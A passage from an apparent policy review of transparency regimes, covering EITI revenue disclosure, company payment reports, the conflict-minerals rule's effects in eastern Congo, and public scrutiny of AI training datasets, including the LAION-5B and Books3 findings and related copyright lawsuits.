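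Campaigners supplied much of the information about these cases and have good reason to publicise their successes, so the review would probably have included more examples if payment reports had often led governments to recover money. But the review came early, when companies had published only a few years of reports, and campaigners expected their influence to grow within three to five years. Five years later, most national coordinators of Publish What You Pay still thought their coalitions were getting better at using the data, but they were less optimistic than before (O'Donnell, 2023, *Findings from the PWYP National Coordinators Survey 2023*).

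More data can also produce more leads than anyone can follow up. In Nigeria, an online tool compares the owners of oil, gas and mining companies with lists of politicians and their relatives. It produced over 500 warnings of possible conflicts of interest or irregular records. But the ownership data lacks reliable identifiers, so the tool cannot always confirm that a politician and an owner with the same name are the same person, according to the site.

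### Why few citizens used the data

Voconiq and Square Circle's evaluation covered ten countries and included a survey of 2,879 people in Colombia, Indonesia and Nigeria. Respondents cared most about safety, local jobs, and the social and environmental effects of extraction. They also cared about corruption, but gave fairly low priority to financial transparency and company ownership, which are among the EITI's main subjects. The evaluators found that some local campaign groups, companies and officials did not know what the EITI was.

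People who worked with the EITI were much more positive. They valued the regular meetings between government, companies and civil society, and in Nigeria they said people could now discuss oil money in public without fear of reprisals. That is a benefit, but it comes as much from the meetings and the political protection around them as from the data. The evaluators found few examples of EITI reports exposing corruption.

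Ghana is a good place to look for public use of the data because it has done more than most countries to publish it. It was one of the first EITI pilot countries, and in 2011 it passed a law on how the government must manage and report its oil revenue. The law also created a public committee to monitor the money and explain it to citizens. In *Does information matter?*, Brunnschweiler, Edjekumhene and Lujala (2019) analysed 2016 interviews with 3,526 adults.

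| Question | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had received information on oil, gas or mining revenue in the past year | 31% |
| Had received such information about their own area | 7% |
| Had not heard of the monitoring committee | 77% |
| Had not heard of Ghana's EITI programme | 95% |
| Were dissatisfied with how the government handled oil and gas revenue | 76% |
| Believed they had a right to demand information | 95% |
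| Had discussed the use of the revenue with friends, family or colleagues | 21% |
| Had contacted anyone to ask about it | 6% |

The survey deliberately included many local leaders, who were generally better informed, so the public may have known even less. But leaders did little with what they knew. Of the district assembly members, 92% had not discussed the revenue in meetings with their peers in the previous year.

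Most people were unhappy and thought they had a right to know more, so lack of interest does not fully explain these results. Access was part of the problem. *Transparent for Whom?* (2020), a companion article, found that most Ghanaians had poor access to information they could understand. People who knew more about the revenue were also more likely to discuss it and contact someone, but this does not prove that information made them act, because people who already wanted to act may have looked for information.

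### What happened when people in Mozambique were told

An experiment can separate these explanations. In *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues (2020) studied Cabo Delgado, a poor province in northern Mozambique, after the discovery of an enormous gas field. In March and April 2017, a coalition ran a campaign to tell people how much money the gas might bring and what rights they had to benefit from it. The coalition included the provincial government and Mozambique's EITI programme, according to the paper's 2018 draft.

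The researchers assigned 206 communities at random:

- In 50 communities, the campaign informed only the local leader.
- In 101 communities, it informed the leader and the citizens, using public meetings, a play and door-to-door visits. In 50 of these, small groups of citizens also discussed how to spend the future revenue.
- In 55 communities, there was no campaign.

Over the following months, the researchers measured what people did as well as what they said. To test for elite capture, in which leaders take resources meant for everyone, they gave each leader money to buy food for community meetings and checked how much the leader spent. To measure mobilisation, they offered to add 50% to the money that residents raised for a local project, up to a limit. They took reports of violence from two international databases.

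| Outcome | No campaign | Effect of informing leaders only | Effect of informing citizens too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of food money the leader kept | 23% | Up 14 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Residents' contributions to the local project | – | No clear effect | Up 48% |
| Residents who had attended a community meeting | 89% | No clear effect | Up 4 percentage points |
| Chance of a violent event within 5 km | 13% | No clear effect | Down 9 percentage points |

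Where the campaign informed only leaders, citizens knew no more about the gas discovery than those in communities without a campaign, so the leaders do not seem to have passed the information on. Citizens there also had more contact with their leaders, which Armand and colleagues interpret as an attempt to gain favours. The researchers suggest that these leaders may have felt more powerful because the campaign had singled them out. Where the campaign reached citizens directly, their awareness of the discovery rose by 25 percentage points.

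Violence fell even though armed extremists began attacking the province in October 2017. But the difference in violence between the two versions of the campaign was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not prove that informing citizens prevents more violence than informing leaders alone. The evidence on the food money is stronger because that difference was statistically significant. Adding discussion groups made no clear difference to the results.

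Citizens who heard about the gas became more optimistic that it would benefit them, and violence may have fallen because this made joining an armed group less attractive. If that was the main cause, the effect could disappear unless the benefits arrived. The fall in violence would also be weak evidence that people use published figures to hold officials to account, although the campaign slightly increased demand for accountability.

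Facilitators in this campaign travelled to each community and spoke the local languages, and 91% of the households surveyed in the communities with public campaigns sent someone to a meeting. Putting a payment report on a website is very different. The experiment is therefore good evidence that information can change behaviour when someone delivers it to people, but much weaker evidence about information that people must find for themselves. Delivery can also be hard to get right. In a related experiment in Ghana, separate information campaigns had a positive effect but a combination of them did not, and the evaluators could not explain why, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds studies of development programmes.

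### What outsiders found in open datasets

Some training data is public, so outsiders can download and check it without a developer's help. These checks have led to important discoveries about what AI models learn from.

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5 billion links to web images, with captions. The German non-profit LAION released it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched it for images of child sexual abuse. He started with links that LAION's own software had marked as probably unsafe and used a tool to compare the images with a database of known abuse images. He found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them.

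LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 links that it had matched to lists from child-protection organisations and Thiel's research. It could not delete copies that people had already downloaded, or undo the training of existing models.

Thiel needed the individual links to find these images, as well as access to a database that most people cannot legally compile themselves. A public summary would not have been enough, because it would only have named LAION-5B and described in general terms how the developer removed illegal content.

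In 2020 a programmer, Shawn Presser, put Books3 online, a collection of nearly 200,000 books from a site that shared pirated copies. It became part of the Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models. The Pile's creators openly described where the books came from, but a novelist could not easily tell from the plain text files whether her book was included. In 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner extracted the books' identification numbers and matched most of them to titles and authors. *The Atlantic* turned his results into a search page covering about 183,000 books.

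The Danish Rights Alliance, an anti-piracy group, had already got a major host to take Books3 down that summer, though developers could keep their copies.

Meta named Books3 as a source in its February 2023 technical paper on the first LLaMA model. That July, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta, using the paper to argue that the company had copied their books. Because Meta had named a dataset whose contents outsiders could look up, they could make this argument without a leak or a test of the model. But in 2025 a judge ruled that Meta's training on their books was fair use, largely because they had failed to show that it harmed the market for their work.

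### Searching for one's own work

The *Atlantic* page is one of several tools that let people search a dataset for a particular item, which is close to the membership access that Shen and colleagues recommend. None of these tools can prove that a given developer used the item.

In 2022 the company Spawning launched *Have I Been Trained?*, one of the first tools that let artists search a training dataset. It searches LAION-5B by caption or image. One artist in California used it to look for pictures of her face and found photographs her doctor had taken for her medical records. She had not known they were online. She could have learned from a summary only that the dataset contained personal data.

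The tool also proved useful in court. The artist Sarah Andersen and two others sued Stability AI and other companies in January 2023. The judge dismissed most of their first complaint, but let Andersen's main copyright claim against Stability AI proceed because her search results made it plausible that the company had trained on her work. In American courts, a claim must usually get this far before the plaintiff can demand documents from the other side.

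Website owners got a similar tool in April 2023, when *The Washington Post* published a searchable list of websites in C4, a filtered copy of a public web crawl. Google and Meta had both used C4 to train models. The owner of a small site could search for it in the list and see how much of its text the dataset contained. The official summaries don't include domain lists, so the newspaper's list remains more useful to a small publisher than they are.

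The tools all cover only datasets that journalists can obtain, and the newest models are not necessarily trained on those. In March 2025 *The Atlantic* published an index of Library Genesis, a huge pirate library, after court documents showed that Meta had downloaded books from it. A novelist who finds her book in the index knows only that Meta could have copied it.

### What the case against Anthropic revealed

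Court-ordered disclosure can answer that question. In an American lawsuit, a process called discovery lets each side demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath. The judge can penalize a company that refuses.

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. They started with Books3, because Anthropic had confirmed to the news outlet Proof News that it had used the Pile, a dataset that included Books3. Discovery showed that Books3 was only a small part of what Anthropic had copied. According to a June 2025 ruling by Judge William Alsup, Anthropic had downloaded at least 5 million books from Library Genesis and 2 million from another pirate library. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

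Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic's liability therefore depended on where it got each copy, and a statement that its training data included copyrighted books would not have revealed that.

The records were also good enough to identify individual books. Alsup allowed a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many, for works from the two pirate libraries. Both libraries had been revealed in discovery and had usable catalogues. He did not allow one for Books3, which had made the lawsuit possible but had much poorer records.

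Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers about 482,000 works, at roughly $3,100 each before legal fees. Authors could search an official list of these works for a confirmed answer about individual titles. The list is much shorter than 7 million because it leaves out duplicates and books without a timely US copyright registration, among others.

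Discovery is a poor substitute for a general right to information, though. The authors had to find lawyers, litigate for a year and start with enough evidence to make their claim plausible. Courts often keep the documents confidential, and a settlement ends discovery. Discovery also covers only material relevant to the claim, so a copyright case may reveal nothing about private medical photographs or the people who labelled the data. Many European courts give plaintiffs much narrower powers to demand documents.

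### Has anyone used a public summary?

The best-documented users of the EU's public summaries are the researchers who grade them, although Blankvoort and colleagues hoped that publishers and privacy watchdogs would use the summaries too.

No complaint, licence or lawsuit is publicly known to be based on one of these summaries. Some may exist, because licence negotiations are usually private and complaints to the AI Office can be too. Most of the summaries are also less than a year old, and a lawsuit takes time to prepare. But the summaries give rightsholders little information they can use. A publisher cannot base a claim on a description such as "region-specific portals", or learn from a ticked box for licences whom to approach or what to charge.

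The names of public datasets are the most promising part. If a publisher found its articles in a version of Common Crawl and a developer's summary named that version, the publisher could argue that the developer had probably copied them, much as Silverman and the other authors did with Meta's paper. OpenAI did not name the version, which weakens that argument because its lawyers could reply that the company had used a different one. If the case reached discovery, the publisher could find out which version OpenAI had used.

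## Whether revenue disclosure changed what governments and companies did

Published figures can change conduct even if few people read them, because officials and managers may worry that somebody will. Comparisons of countries that joined the EITI with other countries have produced conflicting results. The best evidence on companies is clearer, and shows that those required to publish payment reports raised their payments to governments by about 12% relative to competitors that did not have to, but also invested less.

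### Conflicting results on the EITI

Studies disagree about whether joining the EITI reduces corruption. *Breaking the resource curse* (Corrigan, 2014) and *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (Sovacool, Walter and colleagues, 2016) found little or no effect. *Extractive Industries and Corruption* (Kasekende, Abuka and Sarr, 2016) found that members' corruption scores got worse. *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe, 2017) found a benefit for countries that depend on minerals, and *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)* (Fenton Villar, 2021) found a benefit for members in general.

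| Study | Countries and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigan | About 200 countries, up to 2009 | Membership reduced the harm that resource wealth does to income, policymaking and the rule of law, but had little effect on corruption, democracy or stability |
| Sovacool and colleagues | The first 16 countries to meet the full standard, 1996–2014 | On most measures, no better than before they complied, and no better than other countries |
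| Kasekende and colleagues | 63 resource-rich countries, 2002–2010 | Worse corruption scores, after a correction for which countries chose to join |
| Papyrakis and colleagues | Countries with and without large mineral sectors, 2002–2011 | Membership offset most or all of the rise in corruption linked to minerals |
| Fenton Villar | Members and comparable non-members | Better corruption scores, most clearly among members that met the full standard |

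The researchers disagree partly because they compared different things. Corrigan looked at countries' levels of corruption, while Papyrakis and colleagues looked at how much corruption scores changed each year. Papyrakis and colleagues argue that change is the fairer test because a new policy could take decades to close the gap between a very corrupt country and a clean one.

A country first commits to the EITI, then becomes a candidate, and may take several more years to meet the full standard. Sovacool and colleagues compared countries before and after that last stage. If a government cleaned up its finances as soon as it announced that it would join, their method would count the improvement in the "before" period. Hakner (2016) explains in *Transparency is not a panacea for the resource curse, new study finds* that their comparison groups were broad and included poor countries and members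 of the oil exporters' group OPEC.

The favourable results also depend on technical choices. In the simplest model by Papyrakis and colleagues, dependence on minerals lowered a country's yearly score by 0.147 and commitment to the EITI raised it by 0.160, so the two roughly cancelled out. After they adjusted for income and growth, commitment offset only about three quarters of the reduction. When they measured mineral wealth per person instead of as a share of the economy, most of the EITI effects were no longer statistically significant. They also compared countries with one another, not just each country with its own past, so lasting differences between members and non-members could explain part of the result.

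### Countries choose whether to join

The most serious difficulty is self-selection: a government's reasons for joining the EITI may also affect corruption.

A simple comparison can overstate the EITI's benefits. If a reforming president joins the EITI and also replaces the corrupt heads of the tax and customs agencies, corruption may fall, and someone making a simple comparison would credit the EITI with the whole improvement. The EITI can also look harmful when a government joins because its finances are getting worse and it needs debt relief, since the EITI then appears to have caused a decline that had already begun.

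Both kinds of government seem to have joined. Kasekende and colleagues found that poorer countries and those with less investment were more likely to join. They also repeat an allegation that the Republic of Congo opened its oil accounts to auditors mainly to obtain debt relief, and a suggestion that Nigeria's president wanted to repair his country's reputation. David-Barrett and Okamura, in *The Transparency Paradox*, examined why corrupt countries join and concluded that membership nevertheless reduces corruption, because it makes governments build institutions in which companies and civil society have a say.

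Öge (2016) found that foreign investment rose immediately after countries joined the EITI, and concluded that leaders use it to strengthen their international prestige. If Öge is right, a government can get much of the benefit of joining before it has published anything. But the independent evaluation of 2022 found few cases in which the EITI had influenced private investors, which is hard to reconcile with Öge's finding.

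Kasekende and colleagues tried to correct for self-selection by jointly estimating which countries joined the EITI and how their corruption scores changed. They used a World Bank index, rescaled to run from 0 for the least corrupt to 1 for the most. Membership had no significant effect without the correction, but with it, membership worsened the score by an estimated 0.06 to 0.07. According to their model, the countries that joined had unmeasured advantages that should have improved their scores, so their average performance implied that membership had made the scores worse.

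There are good reasons to doubt this result:

- **The correction rests on a strong assumption.** Investment in 2002 must affect whether a country joined, but must not otherwise affect how its corruption score changed afterwards. Investment and corruption are probably too closely connected for that.
- **Many members joined late.** Membership grew mostly after 2008, so for many countries much of the period from 2002 to 2010 came before they joined.
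- **The same method gives an odd result elsewhere.** Countries where the Publish What You Pay coalition was active also appeared to get worse, by 0.07 to 0.08. It is hard to see how campaigners could have increased corruption that much.

Fenton Villar dealt with the problem differently, by giving more weight to non-members that resembled members at the start and then comparing how the two groups' scores changed. This removes measurable differences between the groups, such as income, but not differences that nobody recorded, such as a new president's determination to reform.

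### Why corruption scores are a weak yardstick

All these studies of corruption rely on indices built largely from the opinions of experts and business people. Few better measures are available for many countries, because officials do not record the bribes they take.

The indices are also broad. The World Bank's covers corruption ranging from petty bribes to the capture of the state by private interests. A police officer who demands money at a roadblock affects the same score as a minister who steals oil revenue, so a government could reduce corruption in its oil payments without changing its score much.

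Scores also change very little. In the data that Kasekende and colleagues used, the average rose from 0.65 in 2002 to 0.66 in 2010 for EITI members, and from 0.54 to 0.57 for other countries. Researchers are trying to explain these small changes in a measure based on opinion. Kasekende and colleagues attribute to membership an effect several times larger than the average change in either group.

Transparency can distort experts' ratings of corruption in either direction. Experts may think better of a government because it has joined an anti-corruption scheme, even if its officials steal as much as before. Or an EITI report may reveal years of theft, making the country look more corrupt just as its government starts to deal with the problem.

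### Zambia and its synthetic twin

Zambia shows how hard it is to separate a change in reputation from the effect of publishing figures. In *Evaluating the impact of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) on corruption*, Fenton Villar and Papyrakis (2017) compared the country with a "synthetic Zambia", a weighted average of countries outside the EITI. They chose the weights so that the average closely matched Zambia's corruption scores and other characteristics from 2002 to 2006. Any later gap between the two was their estimate of the EITI's effect.

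The analysis measures changes from 2007, when the World Bank studied whether Zambia should join the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative. The table shows how much Zambia's corruption score rose at each stage relative to a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries chosen to resemble Zambia before 2007. Higher scores mean less perceived corruption.

| Stage | Transparency International index (0 to 10) | World Bank index (−2.5 to 2.5) |
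|---|---|---|
| World Bank review, 2007 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| Commitment, 2008 | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| Candidate, 2009–11 | +0.09 a year | −0.02 a year |
| Full compliance, 2012–14 | Not comparable | +0.02 a year |

The largest gains came before Zambia became a candidate, and countries don't have to publish reports until that stage. So published figures can't have caused most of the improvement. Fenton Villar and Papyrakis suggest that the government's plans were a credible signal, and that corrupt officials became more careful because they expected exposure. But other events in those years could also have affected the scores. In May 2007, for example, a London court found that former president Frederick Chiluba and his associates had conspired to take about $46 million from the Zambian state, in a case that Zambia's government had brought.

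The statistical evidence is also mixed. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the analysis for countries that had not joined, treating them as if they had. On the Transparency International index, 26% of those countries had an average yearly gap at least as large as Zambia's. After the researchers adjusted for how badly some synthetic twins fitted, the figure was 2%. On the World Bank index, the overall gain was not significant in any test.

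Fenton Villar and Papyrakis think progress may have stalled because Zambia's EITI administrators had no legal power to make companies comply, and because there was little information on how discrepancies in its reports were resolved. They also cite a study by Etter in which corruption fell in Peru but rose in Mali after each joined the EITI. An average across all members would hide that difference.

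### A successful norm with uncertain benefits

The EITI could be a success or a disappointment depending on which of its goals one has in mind. Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala, in *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?*, separate three kinds:

- **Institutional goals** concern the EITI's own standing, such as whether it becomes a recognised brand and makes transparency a global norm.
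- **Operational goals** concern what it produces, such as annual reports, public engagement and a place for civil society on the groups that oversee the work.
- **Developmental goals** concern people's lives, and include less corruption and more revenue for the state.

A review of EITI evaluations found that the initiative had done best on its institutional goals and had met some of its operational ones. For developmental goals, *Has the EITI been successful?* (Lujala, Rustad and Le Billon, 2017), a shorter version of the review that covers 50 evaluations, points to a gap in the evidence on how membership would lead to better lives. This gap does not show that the EITI failed. 3ie, which assesses the quality of such reviews, has low confidence in this one because it counts favourable and unfavourable studies, which can give a weak study as much influence as a strong one.

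The independent evaluation of 2022 did not fill that gap. Its four main recommendations, according to UK EITI's *Independent evaluation of EITI published*, were "Measuring what matters", making the standard more modular, making the EITI "real" for local communities, and reinvesting in cooperation between governments, companies and civil society. The country studies, published by the EITI (2022), include a heading, phrased as a question, about whether the United Kingdom combines "very high levels of transparency" with "a struggle for relevance and impact". The discussion of Zambia is about its oversight group's role as a think tank that drives wider change.

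### How Rauter compared companies

The effects of payment reports are easier to study than those of EITI membership because the law required some companies to publish the reports and exempted their competitors. *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment* (Rauter, 2020) uses this difference to estimate what the reports changed.

1. **He identified the companies that had to report.** The rules took effect in Norway for financial years starting in 2014, in the United Kingdom, France and Canada in 2015, and in most other European countries in 2016. Rauter collected reports from 308 oil, gas and mining companies. Companies with neither a headquarters nor a listing in Europe or Canada did not have to report, so they served as the comparison group.
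2. **He found payment figures from before the rules.** The companies' own reports could not supply these, so he took figures for 2010 to 2016 from the EITI reports of 13 countries, including Ghana, Iraq and Zambia. Those reports covered both groups of companies.
3. **He compared changes within the same country and year.** This removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new tax or a fall in the copper price. He also adjusted for each company's size, profitability and debt.
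4. **He checked the earlier trends.** Payments by the two groups had moved in similar ways before the rules, which makes it more plausible that they would have continued to do so.

The third step is the most important. Suppose two copper companies each pay a government $100 million a year, and only one has to report its payments. The price of copper then falls, and the company that does not have to report pays only $75 million, while the reporting company pays $84 million. The reporting company's payments have fallen too, but they are 12% higher than if they had fallen as much as its competitor's.

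Rauter found an effect of roughly that size. He measured payments relative to each company's total assets, and his other results came from separate data on investment, licences and wells.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Reporting companies' payments to governments | Up about 12% |
| Their new investment in producing countries | Down 28% |
| Their chance of bidding in an African oil or gas auction | Down 10 percentage points |
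| Output per well where a non-reporting company took over a share of a licence | Down about 3.5% |

This comparison is much more convincing than the comparisons between countries, because no company could avoid the rules simply by declining to join, and the outcome is a sum of money that both the company and the government reported. But the payment figures stop in 2016, when most companies had been reporting for only a year or two. The oil price also collapsed from the middle of 2014, just as the rules began, and Rauter's method removes the effect of that collapse only if it affected both groups equally.

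### Fear of exposure

Rauter argues that companies paid more because they feared for their reputations. A firm that pays suspiciously little for a country's oil may lose customers, investors or staff once the figure is public.

The results fit this explanation. Payments rose more at companies that campaign groups had already targeted and at those the business press covered heavily. They rose by around 32% in very corrupt countries, compared with 9% elsewhere. The increase was concentrated among companies that mostly paid royalties, licence fees and other charges over which local officials have some discretion, rather than corporate income tax.

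This helps explain how the reports could have mattered even though campaigners rarely won money or changed a decision by using them. If a company corrects its payments before anyone complains, campaigners have nothing to find. The threat from campaigners must still be credible, and the companies that responded most were those with the most reason to expect an attack.

Evidence from a newer EU rule gives this idea some support. From 2026, the rule requires large multinational companies in all industries to publish key financial figures for each country. Soffe and Incerti (2026), in *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming*, found that companies under heavier media scrutiny raised their effective tax rates by 5 to 8 percentage points after the announcement, before any reports were available.

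Rauter could not observe bribes, so he cannot tell whether companies paid governments more because they had stopped bribing officials for special treatment, or because they had never bribed anyone and wanted to look more generous. Ending bribery would be a bigger achievement, but governments receive more money in both cases.

### What producing countries may have lost

The fall in investment makes it uncertain whether producing countries gained overall. Higher payments make some projects unprofitable, and a company that has to report may leave those projects to a competitor that doesn't.

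The 28% is a difference between two groups, so total investment may have fallen by much less. Suppose each group would have invested $100 million without the rules. If reporting companies instead invest $86 million and their competitors $114 million, the gap is $28 million, but the country receives the same total. Rauter found that non-reporting companies invested more after the rules took effect, and that the total number of auction bids stayed about the same. The rules seem to have shifted investment between companies more than they reduced it overall.

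Before the rules, the companies that would later have to report got more oil and gas out of each well, on average, than their competitors. Output fell when a less productive company took a share of a licence, and the competitors did not raise their payments to governments. A country could therefore collect more from its existing mines and wells but less from future ones. Rauter's study was not designed to measure the net effect.

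He blames the shift in investment on the rules' uneven coverage, not on disclosure itself, and expected it to weaken if more countries adopted such rules. The United States has since adopted a looser version.

### What share prices suggest

Investors seem to have expected the rules to cost companies money. *The power of financial transparency* (Johannesen and Larsen, 2016) studied 3,642 extraction companies, 1,978 of them listed in Europe. It measured how the European-listed shares moved in the four days starting on each of four dates in the making of the EU law.

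The shares fell around the first two dates, when the European Parliament endorsed the idea (8 March 2011) and when negotiators agreed on the law (9 April 2013). The estimated size of the fall depends on how one assumes the shares would have moved without these events.

| Benchmark for the shares | March 2011 | April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| A global share index | −4.6% | −5.1% |
| The index, adjusted for how closely the shares usually follow it | −6.0% | −6.0% |
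| Extraction companies listed only outside Europe | −2.3% | −2.5% |

Prices barely reacted to the two final votes later in 2013, probably because investors already expected the law to pass.

Johannesen and Larsen conclude that companies had been profiting from tax evasion and that investors expected disclosure to reduce those profits. The cost of preparing the reports can't explain the fall in share prices, since the British tax authority put it at only about $0.3 million per company. But the fall is also consistent with investors worrying that competitors would learn the companies' secrets or, as Rauter's later results suggest, win more of the licences.

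Other news could also have moved the shares. The first four-day period ended on the day of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, and the second on a day when the price of gold dropped sharply. The last row of the table best guards against such shocks because it makes a comparison with mining companies elsewhere, which the shocks would also have hit. Its estimates are less than half as large as those in the row above. Johannesen and Larsen suggest that this is because investors thought other countries might copy the EU, which would have lowered share prices outside Europe too. Bad news for the whole industry could equally explain part of the larger figures.

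Other studies of share prices found mixed results. Rauter estimated that share prices fell 2.8% around the main steps towards the European and Canadian rules, a loss of about $1.6 billion for the average company in his sample. Linder and Marbuah (2019) found no systematic fall around the steps towards Canada's law. Share prices are therefore weaker evidence than the payments themselves, which show what companies did rather than what investors expected.

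### Why compulsory company reports may do more

Company payments can rise without any change in a country's corruption score, because a minister can still steal a royalty that a company has paid in full. Payment reports mainly put pressure on the company they name, which decides how hard to push for a low payment. The EITI is also meant to change how governments behave, but it depends on those governments to join, publish the figures and tolerate the people who use them.

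*Voluntary, Self-Regulatory and Mandatory Disclosure of Oil and Gas Company Payments* (Healy and Serafeim, 2015) found that very few oil and gas companies published their payments before they had to, so requiring disclosure seems to matter. A company that publishes alone takes all the risk of criticism and gives information to its competitors.

The form of publication may also matter. The EITI reports in Rauter's study already gave each company's total payments in a country, yet companies paid more once the European and Canadian rules applied to them. Those rules added figures for each project and required each company to publish its worldwide payments itself, in a single document. Rauter's comparison can't show which of these changes led companies to pay more. It also can't show whether the EITI had raised payments earlier, since both groups of companies appeared in its reports.

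The EU's training-data rule avoids the uneven coverage that pushed investment towards non-reporting companies, because it covers general-purpose models on the EU market wherever their developers are based. Payment reports threatened companies because a campaigner can compare a royalty with the amount of copper a mine produced and accuse a named company of paying too little. The EU rule is much less threatening to developers, because a summary that gives "over 10 trillion tokens" and a few types of website contains no figure that would embarrass them if it were publicised.

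## Whether sourcing disclosure changed supply chains, and whom it hurt

The conflict minerals rule led more companies to use audited smelters, but it also led many buyers to stop taking minerals from Central Africa, where people who depended on mining lost income. Most studies that measure violence in eastern Congo from July 2010, when Congress passed the law behind the rule, find that it increased, especially around gold mines.

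### Buyers turned to audited smelters

The clearest change is in the smelters that companies name in their reports. Baik and colleagues found that, on average, 44.6% of the smelters a company named had passed the industry's audit in 2014, rising to 81.9% in 2018. The share of companies with a policy of dropping risky smelters rose from 45% in 2015 to 64% in 2017.

A company's figure can rise because it drops an uncertified smelter, or because a smelter it already uses passes the audit. Baik and colleagues looked for actual switching by comparing how many companies listed each smelter before and after it passed, allowing for trends in the smelter's country. About 23 more companies listed a smelter once it was certified, a modest gain given that the average certified smelter appeared on 436 companies' lists in 2018. The number of new customers may be smaller still, since suppliers' smelter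 lists are often too broad.

Publicity seems to have mattered a little. When a company's reports were downloaded 100 more times in a year, its share of certified smelters was about 1.2 percentage points higher two years later, but the average company's reports had only 84 downloads a year. Fewer than half of companies named their smelters, and those with poor records had good reason not to, so the averages probably overstate how well companies as a whole did.

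Outsiders also learned more about the industry from the lists. *Supply Chain Due Diligence* (Moreau-Kastler and Varaschin, 2025) counts 1,041 important smelters and refiners of tin, tantalum and tungsten in the early reports, up from about 180 that authorities had publicly identified before. Baik and colleagues could match the names to only 301 plants in the industry's database, so the larger number may include duplicates.

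### Many buyers left the region

Trade records show a much bigger change. *No Blood in my Mobile* (Moreau-Kastler, 2026) compared exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten from the Congo and its neighbours between 2006 and 2017 with the same countries' exports of other minerals, such as copper and cobalt. It then made the same comparison for the rest of the world. It left out gold, which is harder to trace.

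Exports of the three metals to most destinations fell by 76.5% on this measure, about the effect of a 25% tariff. The figure is relative, so if a country's tin exports halve while its copper exports double, tin has fallen by 75% relative to copper. The actual volume of the region's exports dropped to 60% of its 2009 level in 2011 and did not fully recover until 2017. Other producers' exports rose by 22%.

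Some of the trade was rerouted through what Moreau-Kastler calls legal havens, countries whose laws make it easy to hide who is trading what. Exports to havens held up much better than exports elsewhere, and the fall was no longer statistically significant when averaged over all destinations. The havens that gained were mostly places with their own metal industries, such as Switzerland and Malaysia, where smelting can hide an ore's origin. She attributes 18% of the drop in exports to traders using havens to avoid the rule.

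Buying Congolese minerals was still legal, but checking a mine was slow and uncertain, and the Congo supplied only a small part of the world's tin and tungsten, so it was easier for companies to buy elsewhere. In 2011 two coalitions of electronics companies, whose members included Apple, HP and Nokia, announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that could not prove their minerals did not fund conflict. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, then stopped buying from the country, according to *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018). Mines with no armed group nearby also lost their customers unless they could prove that their minerals did not fund conflict.

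Disclosure does not always drive buyers away. A California law makes companies publish how they check their suppliers for human rights abuses. According to *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (2022), companies then checked their suppliers more, and the suppliers' human rights performance improved, particularly where campaign groups applied pressure. The law does not single out a region, so a company can't comply simply by buying elsewhere.

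### How a boycott could cause violence

Suppose an armed group controls a tin mine and takes $1 a day from each of 500 miners. It has a reason to keep the miners working and to keep rival groups out. If buyers leave and 400 miners stop work, its income falls from $500 a day to $100. The group may now do better by looting villages or fighting for a gold mine.

Gold is attractive to smugglers because they can carry a valuable amount in a pocket, whereas tin ore is bulky and needs a smelter. Most Congolese gold also goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where an American reporting rule has less influence.

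Miners who lose their work may turn to crime or join an armed group, and their families have less to spend on food and medicine. Up to 16% of the Congo's people depend on artisanal mining, which is small-scale and done mostly by hand. Bloem estimated in *The Unintended Consequences of Regulating ‘Conflict Minerals’ in Africa’s Great Lakes Region* that the number of workers at targeted mines fell by about half. Armed groups became only slightly less likely to be present.

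Supporters of the law accepted that miners would suffer at first, but expected armed groups to weaken as their money ran out. In 2014, 70 academics and other experts replied in an open letter that the campaign had misunderstood the war. Disputes over land and political power had started much of the fighting, and armed groups had other ways to earn money, including charcoal, cannabis and palm oil.

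### Violence and infant deaths after 2010

Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, tested the theory with monthly records of violence from 2004 to 2012 and a map of 659 artisanal mines. They compared territories (districts within a province) targeted by the policy with others in eastern Congo, before and after July 2010. The chance of armed groups looting civilians rose by at least 143%, and battles became more likely in territories with gold. Satellite images supported their account of the boycott, because deforestation slowed around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines but not around gold mines.

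Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines and three more years of data. Surveyors had not reached many of the added mines for the first map, partly because of the danger, so that map may have over-represented accessible mines that the boycott was more likely to affect. The table shows changes in the monthly chance of each kind of violence, relative to its level before the law.

| Type of violence | Average targeted territory, to 2012 | Average targeted territory, to 2015 | Change linked to gold mines, to 2015 |
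|---|---|---|---|
| Looting | +89% | No clear change | +51% |
| Battles | +42% | +46%, weak evidence | +44% |
| Violence against civilians | +52% | No clear change | +28% |

The last column is for a territory with the average number of gold mines. Every ten gold mines added 1.2 percentage points to the monthly chance of a battle. The average targeted territory had about 47, so its chance rose by 5.6 points from 12.7%, a 44% increase. Riots also increased, from a low level. There was weak evidence that looting fell where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common, but miners had also moved away from those areas, so the people who stayed may have been no safer.

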